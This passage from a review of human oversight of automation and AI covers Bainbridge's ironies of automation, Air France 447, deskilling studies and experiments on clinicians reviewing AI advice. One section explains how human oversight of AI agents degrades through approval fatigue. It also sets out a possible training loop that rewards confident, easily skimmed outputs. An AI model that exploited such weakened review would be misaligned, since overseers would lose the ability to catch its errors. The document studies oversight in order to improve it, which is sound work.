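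Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard all four properties as necessary, but do not claim that they are jointly sufficient. Each property is a matter of degree, and the researchers do not say how much is enough in a given setting. Without a threshold, a designer can say that one car is under more meaningful control than another, but not whether either is under enough control.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, offers a procedure for any autonomous system. Analysts first divide the system into parts and sort them by distance from the machine. The machine, its user and any remote supervisor are nearest, followed by designers, trainers and the surroundings, and then by government, regulators and society. They then work out who can control operations directly, who can influence them from a distance, and how each can improve,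 whether through experience, training, software updates or new laws. They test for tracing by following the chain of control and checking each person's knowledge and ability, and for tracking by asking whether the machine's behaviour fits human reasons.

The procedure is more developed for tracing than for tracking. For automated driving, Calvert and others had already built a model that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Calvert admits that tracking is harder to capture, because analysts have to define and validate the relevant reasons separately for every system. In healthcare, Calvert found no frameworks that explicitly apply the concept, and explains their absence by saying that a clear human controller is always in charge. This explanation is weak, because the account began from the observation that a clearly identified human may control very little.

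Some researchers have tried to measure meaningful control in people at work. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* describes an attempt to make tracking usable for robots by ordering human reasons into values, norms, plans and intentions. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of how drivers interact with a partly automated car with questionnaires about how much control they experience. The questionnaire answers are relevant to tracing, which depends partly on whether people are aware of their own role, but they reveal less about tracking. A driver may feel fully in control of a car that recognises pedestrians by the wrong feature, much as the classifier recognised wolves by the snow. The driver's answers would not reveal this error, but testing the car where that feature is missing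 could.

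## Why supervising automation is hard

A driver who feels in control of a partly automated car may still fail to take over when it makes a mistake. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long tried to explain why even skilled and conscientious supervisors fail in this way. Much of their work began in industrial plants and cockpits, and they now apply it to AI.

### What automation leaves to people

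Most later work builds on an argument in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). The paper is mainly about process industries, where operators keep temperatures, flows and pressures at their targets. Designers automate such plants because they regard operators as unreliable and inefficient. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so operators are left with an arbitrary collection of other tasks. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

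Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with a few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and the process swings around the target. An operator who has spent years watching the system may have lost this skill. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is wrong, and they then need more skill than usual.

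Operators need knowledge as well as manual skill. They learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. They also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the plant is doing, but a supervisor who has to step in at once has no time to do this. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, because later supervisors would not have that experience.

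A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer considers more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The controller may also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

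Most of this is argument. Bainbridge drew on studies of process operators for the contrast between beginners and experts, and on laboratory experiments for the limits of attention, but gave no figures on how often people fail when they take over from automation.

### Vigilance and the out-of-the-loop problem

The attention experiments go back to the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. "Cannot" is a little strong, since Mackworth's watchers still caught many of the later jumps, but the decline is a good reason not to rely on a person alone to spot a rare fault. An alarm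 can detect such faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

People who monitor a process instead of carrying it out can lose skill and, even when they stay alert, lose track of what is going on. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the loss of awareness by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules, and then making the system fail. Participants who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley attributes the loss to poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency and reduced mental engagement.

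### Time to intervene

A supervisor can prevent harm only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where $t_{\text{harm}}$ runs from the start of the failure to the harm, and $t_{\text{act}}$ includes the time an action needs to take effect. With an insulin pump, this last delay can be long. Being out of the loop lengthens the first two terms on the left.

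Bainbridge argued that the right response to a fault depends on how quickly the process can fail. If the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down by hand. If it can fail within seconds, as a pressurised water reactor can, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For failures of intermediate speed, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised repeatedly in a realistic simulator.

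Workload imposes a similar limit. If an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day and one person reviews them for 480 minutes without a break, the reviewer has 28.8 seconds for each. That may be enough to spot an obvious mistake in a short message. But if a proper check takes five minutes, the reviewer can check only 96 outputs, and checking all 1,000 would take eleven people. Checking 96 at random can reveal a recurring fault. If ten of the 1,000 outputs contained the same fault, the sample would have about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them. However, it would still miss more than 90 per cent of individual errors.

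### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers turned off the protection that normally keeps pilots from stalling the aircraft. The two co-pilots had to fly by hand while the captain was resting. According to the final report by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, the speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. If the pilots had kept the aircraft's pitch and thrust steady, the flight could probably have continued. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

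The pilots noticed the problem quickly and acted within seconds, but they never understood what was happening. An alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected, and one of them soon remarked that they had lost the speed readings. The BEA found that the crew did not identify the stall, although a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had to work out the situation from the beginning. By then the crew had less time to save the aircraft than the time left before impact, because a stall becomes harder to recover from as it develops.

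The accident fits Bainbridge's account well. Airliners normally cruise on autopilot, so the co-pilots had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, and they had not been trained to do so or to handle unreliable airspeed there. Poor design also contributed. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the data and the stall warning stopped. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. Even a well-practised crew might have found this confusing, so we cannot determine from the accident how much harm came from lack of skill.

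In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. The results support Bainbridge's concern about knowledge more than her concern about manual skill.

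### The automation conundrum

Endsley generalises from about 30 years of such research in what she calls the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. Christopher Wickens, another human-factors researcher, describes a related "lumberjack effect", in which automation improves routine performance but can worsen outcomes in unusual situations.

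It does not follow that reliable automation makes people less safe overall. Let $f$ be the chance that the automation on a flight fails dangerously, and $r$ the chance that the crew then recovers. The chance of an accident from this cause is

$$f(1-r)$$

Suppose that one system fails on 1 flight in 1,000 and its crews recover 90 per cent of the time, which gives 1 accident in 10,000 flights. A better system fails on 1 flight in 100,000, but its crews are so out of practice that they recover only 10 per cent of the time, which gives about 1 accident in 111,000 flights. The second system is eleven times safer, although its crews rescue very few flights. But a regulator might wrongly assume that the crews would still recover 90 per cent of the time, and so expect 1 accident in a million flights when the true rate would be nine times higher.

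The figures in this paragraph are invented. Commercial aviation has become much safer while cockpits have become more automated. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death fell from 1 per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and training also improved over that time, so the trend does not show how much automation contributed, but it does make it hard to argue that automation has made flying more dangerous overall. Endsley cites a study that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand or work with the automation. That count shows the problem is real but leaves out the accidents that automation prevented.

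### Five ironies of AI

Endsley argues that AI has all these difficulties, plus five "ironies" of its own. The first is that AI "is still not that intelligent", so people will have to make up for its failings. This claim has held up poorly. Endsley based it partly on the ChatGPT of early 2023, which she described as a mimic that could only rephrase its underlying data. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's o1-preview, no longer a recent model, matched or outperformed doctors in demanding tests of diagnosis.

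The other four problems depend less on AI being weak, and most get worse as it improves. The second is that people find a more intelligent and adaptive system harder to understand. A system that learns from data has no explicit rules for its supervisor to study, and its behaviour may change after the supervisor has got used to it.

Endsley's third irony is that more capable AI makes people worse at compensating for its shortcomings. People who know they have lost track of a situation tend to slow down and look for more information, but often they do not realize it. Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very weak correlation between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were. In a study of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46 per cent believed Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 per cent reported increased complacency. Both could be true, because a driver may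 look around more at some moments and pay less attention at others.

The fourth irony is that greater intelligence makes a system's limits and biases harder to find, so users cannot tell when to rely on it. In an interview in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley gives the example of an image generator that nearly always draws doctors as men. That bias is easy to see, but a more advanced system's biases may be harder to recognise. The fifth irony is that natural, fluent language makes it harder to judge whether a system is trustworthy, because the system states errors as fluently as facts.

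The evidence for these ironies is uneven. Experiments and surveys support the third, at least for earlier kinds of automation. The claim that each problem worsens as AI becomes more capable is largely an extrapolation.

### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before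 the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they carried out without it in the three months afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

The total number of examinations also rose over the same period, from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections, including that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

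In the later period, doctors who had the software's help found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of 734 examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before it arrived. If they had simply come to depend on the software, we would expect them to do at least as well with it as they had before. The difference could be due to chance, but a heavier workload or a change in patients might explain the declines both with and without the software.

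Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of AI use. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared rooms with and without AI in Japan over three years. The Japanese study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

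| Study | Examinations without AI | When doctors worked without AI | Change in detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 1,443 | On some days, while using AI on others | Adenomas: 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 3,274 | Before AI arrived and after its removal | Polyps of 5 mm or more: 28.3% to 27.2% (experienced doctors), 31.9% to 36.3% (inexperienced); neither significant |
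| Okumura and colleagues | 2,356 | In some rooms, while using AI in others | Adenomas: no decline |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the doctors probably became less attentive on days without AI but kept their ability to find adenomas. The Japanese doctors also switched between working with and without AI and did not get worse, though three years of ordinary learning may have hidden a loss of skill. The Norwegian result is also a weak test for experienced doctors, because AI did not improve their detection and they may never have relied on it. *Reply to Henry and East*, a 2026 response to critics of the Japanese study, concludes that the research varies too much for a definitive answer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, rates the Polish finding as a "signal" rather than as demonstrated, which seems about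 right.

Randomised experiments outside medicine provide better evidence that AI can interfere with learning. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent in a follow-up quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without. They did particularly badly on questions about finding errors, a skill that people need when they review AI-written code. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who used AI on 12 problems before losing access to it solved fewer of the last three, and skipped more of them, than people who had worked alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, but participants chose whether to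 ask for help, so those who asked may have differed from those who did not.

These experiments tested people soon after brief use, often on unfamiliar tasks. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that they do not establish a lasting loss of skill. A study of accountants comes closer to Bainbridge's worry. According to Scientific American, the accountants had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade, and when it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. AI can also build skill. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees who practised suturing with AI guidance did better than a control group on six measures in a final test without the guidance.

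Losing a skill matters only if somebody will still need it. The surgeon Nabil Chehade told Tanner that he once worried about younger colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery and did not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery. His argument holds when doctors can use the new technology to deal with its failures too, but not when they have to work without it or judge whether its output is wrong.

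### Overseeing AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to do their own work while supervising an agent. The agent produces plans, reasoning and calls to other software faster than they can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it will do, or assuming code is correct because it passes its tests.

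Users of autonomous systems get less practice in weighing evidence and considering alternatives, and newcomers may never learn the work well enough to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues add that if tired users approve whatever reads fluently, training on their approvals will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will make the next round of review even less careful.

This position paper's claims have different kinds of support. Users' own reports and early studies of programmers support the claim about approval fatigue, and the learning experiments support the claim about newcomers. Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop "potential" and do not demonstrate it. Much of their evidence also concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people who only supervise it, so it may be more accurate to say that *using* agents weakens the people who will have to oversee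 them.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. This shows that adapting will be harder, but not that people will fail. Employers could also help, for instance by scheduling breaks and regular work without AI.

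### Human variability as an asset

In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) think that the field of human factors has gone wrong by treating people as unreliable machine parts. They argue that work never goes quite as designers imagine, and that systems function because people adjust. In one study they cite, a new system for monitoring heart-bypass patients did not show anaesthetic teams what they needed, so the teams devised an elaborate set-up routine to go through before each operation. If a designer had eliminated this kind of variability in how people work, the teams could not have used their workaround.

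Hollnagel and Dekker are wary of training that only teaches people to follow a specification, but they value training that extends what people can do. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no further training to fly it, and did not tell them about software that could push the nose down. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority notes that two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The pilots were in the loop but had little chance of understanding the failure in time.

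Hollnagel and Dekker argue from cases and do not estimate how often human adjustment prevents or causes accidents. They largely agree with Bainbridge on training, however. Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general strategies because no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen, and warned that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators rarely get to practise.

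## What experiments show about clinicians checking AI advice

Medicine has given human review of AI its most direct tests, because researchers can show clinicians wrong advice on cases with known answers and count how often they catch it. Much policy assumes that they will. According to BMJ (2026), the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The safety argument for this policy is:

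1. AI systems make errors that could harm patients.
2. Clinicians who check AI output can recognise many of these errors.
3. They will act on what they recognise.
4. Their interventions do less harm than they prevent.
5. So AI output is safer with a clinician's check than without one.

AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cautions that people are not always the effective and consistent reviewers that this approach requires.

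The conclusion compares reviewed AI with unreviewed AI, but the comparison with clinicians working alone also matters. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, suggest that oversight succeeds if clinician and AI together either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than the clinician alone. The same system can do well on one comparison and badly on the other. A hospital deciding whether to require review of a system it already relies on needs the comparison with the AI alone, while a hospital deciding whether to introduce the system needs the comparison with its own doctors.

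### When review reduces errors

Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. A reviewer corrects a share $c$ of the wrong outputs, which leaves $e(1-c)$ of all cases wrong. The reviewer also mistakenly overturns a share $w$ of the correct outputs, which adds $(1-e)w$. The final error rate is

$$e(1-c)+(1-e)w$$

This is lower than $e$ only if

$$ec > (1-e)w, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad e > \frac{w}{c+w}$$

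Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 per cent of an AI's wrong outputs and overturns 5 per cent of its correct ones. Review would lower an AI error rate of 30 per cent to 21.5 per cent, but raise one of 10 per cent to 10.5 per cent. The break-even point is about 11 per cent. A more accurate AI leaves the reviewer fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to overturn. If the AI erred in only 1 per cent of cases, this reviewer would have to overturn fewer than about 1 in 250 correct outputs to reduce errors overall.

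The formula counts all errors equally, but the fourth premise is about harm. If the errors a reviewer catches are on average $h$ times as harmful as those they introduce, review reduces harm when $ech > (1-e)w$. A reviewer who catches a few catastrophic mistakes may therefore be worth having even if they add a larger number of trivial ones.

### How often AI is wrong

In the 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested 20 language models and four medical AI tools that search reference sources before answering. They used 100 cases based on real questions from primary care doctors to specialists at Stanford, and panels of physicians rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 per cent for doing nothing.

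More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as a necessary test that the system never mentioned. The automatic grader often counted a step as missing if the answer only implied it, so the true rates may be lower. But omissions are a problem for the second premise, because a reviewer can examine a wrong drug on the page but has to think of a missing test independently to notice it.

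Some errors also can be seen only across many patients. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors could not have worked out these rates because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

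### Catching a wrong answer

The best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine is Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, over other evidence. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps determine the next step in a patient's care. With each mammogram, they saw a category they believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

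When the suggestion was right, all groups chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8 per cent of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8 per cent and very experienced ones 45.5 per cent. The groups had 11, 11 and only five members respectively, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The AI was simulated, its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences. Every reading came with a suggestion, so we cannot tell how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong without one.

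The same problem affects how some researchers score automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with trainee radiologists in which a response counts as biased whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake anyway. To tell which mistakes the AI caused, researchers need to know how the same people perform without it.

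In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They found a median of 71 per cent of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked alone, but 39 per cent when they used the AI. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that readers take the absence of a prompt as a sign that there is no cancer.

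Experience protects some readers from wrong AI advice, but it is not a dependable safeguard. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked harmless vessels as aneurysms (dangerous bulges in an artery). On the scans with these false marks, inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers gave it in 18 of 30 without AI and 14 of 30 with it, while very experienced readers gave it in 19 of 30 in both conditions. Dratsch's five most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than their colleagues but still followed it often.

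### Noticing that a system has broken down

Clinicians might miss single errors and still notice when a system starts to fail. Schlicker and colleagues tested this by asking 48 participants to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but it was right on only 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the final block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

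Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last, where guessing would have scored 50 per cent. They did worse than the AI in the first block. Later they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. Afterwards, only 12.5 per cent mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, rising to 37.5 per cent when they were asked directly about changes.

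Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer. Their first answers did not get significantly less accurate as the AI deteriorated, so they still had the skill to catch its errors. But they became less confident in those answers, and many changed right ones to wrong ones. In the last block they scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led people to doubt their own judgement before they questioned the AI. A real malfunction may be slower and more subtle than the one in the experiment, or it may last for months, giving a department time to investigate.

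Patients' outcomes might expose an AI's error, but the AI can also influence that evidence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked doctors to treat 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label. The doctors saw each result immediately.

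The doctors gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the "low sensitivity" patients. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50. Fewer of the "low sensitivity" patients recovered because the doctors treated fewer of them. At those treatment rates, a doctor would on average have seen about 65 per cent of the first group and 48 per cent of the second get better, which seemed to confirm the labels. To find the error, a doctor had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

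In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was zero. The AI labels do not explain all of this overestimate, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and there was no group without AI labels for comparison. Vinas and colleagues also accept that deferring to a classification may be sensible for a doctor who knows nothing about a disease. They had not told participants whether anyone had validated the system. Real clinicians would also have a patient's history and other tests.

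### From doubt to action

A clinician who doubts an AI recommendation may still accept it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 AI recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong, each for a different short written case. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, yet accepted half of them. They also rejected 16.5 per cent of the correct ones. After every case they learned whether the AI had been right, which gave them ample reason to become suspicious. This was a pilot study, and the researchers did not verify participants' professional credentials. They also counted 50 missing responses as rejections, which makes the participants look slightly more sceptical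 than they were.

Training does not reliably solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 experiment in which Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations in three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

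Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three flawed ones, the loss on those was about 28 points. The trial does not show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, because every participant had taken the course. It also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

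Qazi and colleagues then tested a warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians worked through six vignettes with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal showing how likely the recommendation was to be right. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the more encouraging results for human review, but the signal was based on ratings from three other language models. Those models did much of the error detection, and the physicians had to act on the warning.

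These failures may also be less specific to automation than the word "automation" suggests. Sánchez cites an experiment in which incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. If people generally find it hard to resist bad advice, replacing the AI with a colleague would not remove the problem, although a colleague would probably make different mistakes.

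### Errors caught and errors introduced

An August 2026 study makes it possible to count both effects of review. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches medical sources and cites them. They rated whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then revise their own.

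Physicians did clearly better with the AI system's advice than on their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

However, CORA alone was right more often. The study's counts imply that it was correct in 644 of the 736 decisions. Physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. The final error rate was therefore 17.4 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for CORA alone. The physicians' involvement could still have reduced harm, but only if the errors they caught were on average more than twice as serious as the ones they introduced.

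Two of the other studies also published enough figures to estimate both shares:

| Reviewers | AI errors corrected ($c$) | Correct outputs overturned ($w$) | Error, AI alone | Error after review | Break-even AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 20% | 20% | 30% | 38% | 51% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 25% | 19% | 30% | 36% | 43% |
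| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 46% | 18% | 30% | 29% | 28% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 34% | 10% | 12.5% | 17.4% | 24% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 50% | 16% | 52% | 34% | 25% |

The last row counts every rejection of wrong advice as a correction, which is generous, because a nurse who rejects a wrong diagnosis may not know the right one. In the mammography rows, some of the overturned outputs may reflect disagreements of little clinical importance. The break-even rates also hold only if people would review a better system in the same way, but they might override it less often if they trusted it more. Even so, none of these groups would have improved on an AI that was wrong in 10 per cent of cases unless they had behaved quite differently.

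Chanda and colleagues also found that physicians were more likely to accept CORA's advice, whether right or wrong, when they thought at least one citation supported it. When a physician had been wrong and CORA was right, the physician adopted its answer 76.9 per cent of the time if they thought at least one citation supported it, and 34 per cent if they thought none did. When the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if they saw a supporting citation, and in 23 of 25 if they saw none.

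Because every answer came with citations, this is only a correlation with the physicians' own ratings. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more favourably. Still, CORA was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most raters thought the citations supported its answer, compared with 65.8 per cent otherwise. Readers who rely on citations will therefore do better on average, but will be poorly protected when a real source appears to support a wrong answer.

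### Doctor and AI compared with AI alone

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of experiments in many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform people alone when they were better than the AI, but to underperform the AI alone when it was better. Vinas and colleagues cite the paper as evidence of synergy, while Schlicker and colleagues cite it as evidence that human involvement can reduce performance.

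According to Sánchez, a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues had 50 physicians work through complex vignettes with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations.

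Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same vignettes and scoring to test whether a better way for clinicians and AI to work together would help. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the clinician, then compare the two analyses and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy US physicians took part. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent. Those who gave their own analysis first scored 75 per cent before seeing the AI's and 82 per cent afterwards. The AI alone scored 87 per cent (the abstract gives 90), which was not significantly different from either assisted group.

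The structured exchange helped physicians, and most of the gap that Goh and colleagues had found disappeared. Everett and colleagues credit the design, but their physicians also had more experience with AI. In their trial, 8 per cent had never used generative AI, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier one. In 8 per cent of the second-opinion cases, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell after the physician consulted the AI. There was still no sign that physicians and AI together did better than the AI alone.

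One reason may be that the two analyses were not really independent, which would make the second less likely to correct errors in the first. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the physician went first, but only 3 per cent of the time when the AI did. The physician's answers apparently influenced the AI despite instructions to ignore them.

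Wu and colleagues tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4, in a randomised part of the NOHARM study. Each of 101 US generalist physicians wrote management plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, and those who used it gained more. But assisted physicians scored below leading models alone. The physicians exchanged fewer than two messages with the AI per case on average and often left out appropriate steps it suggested.

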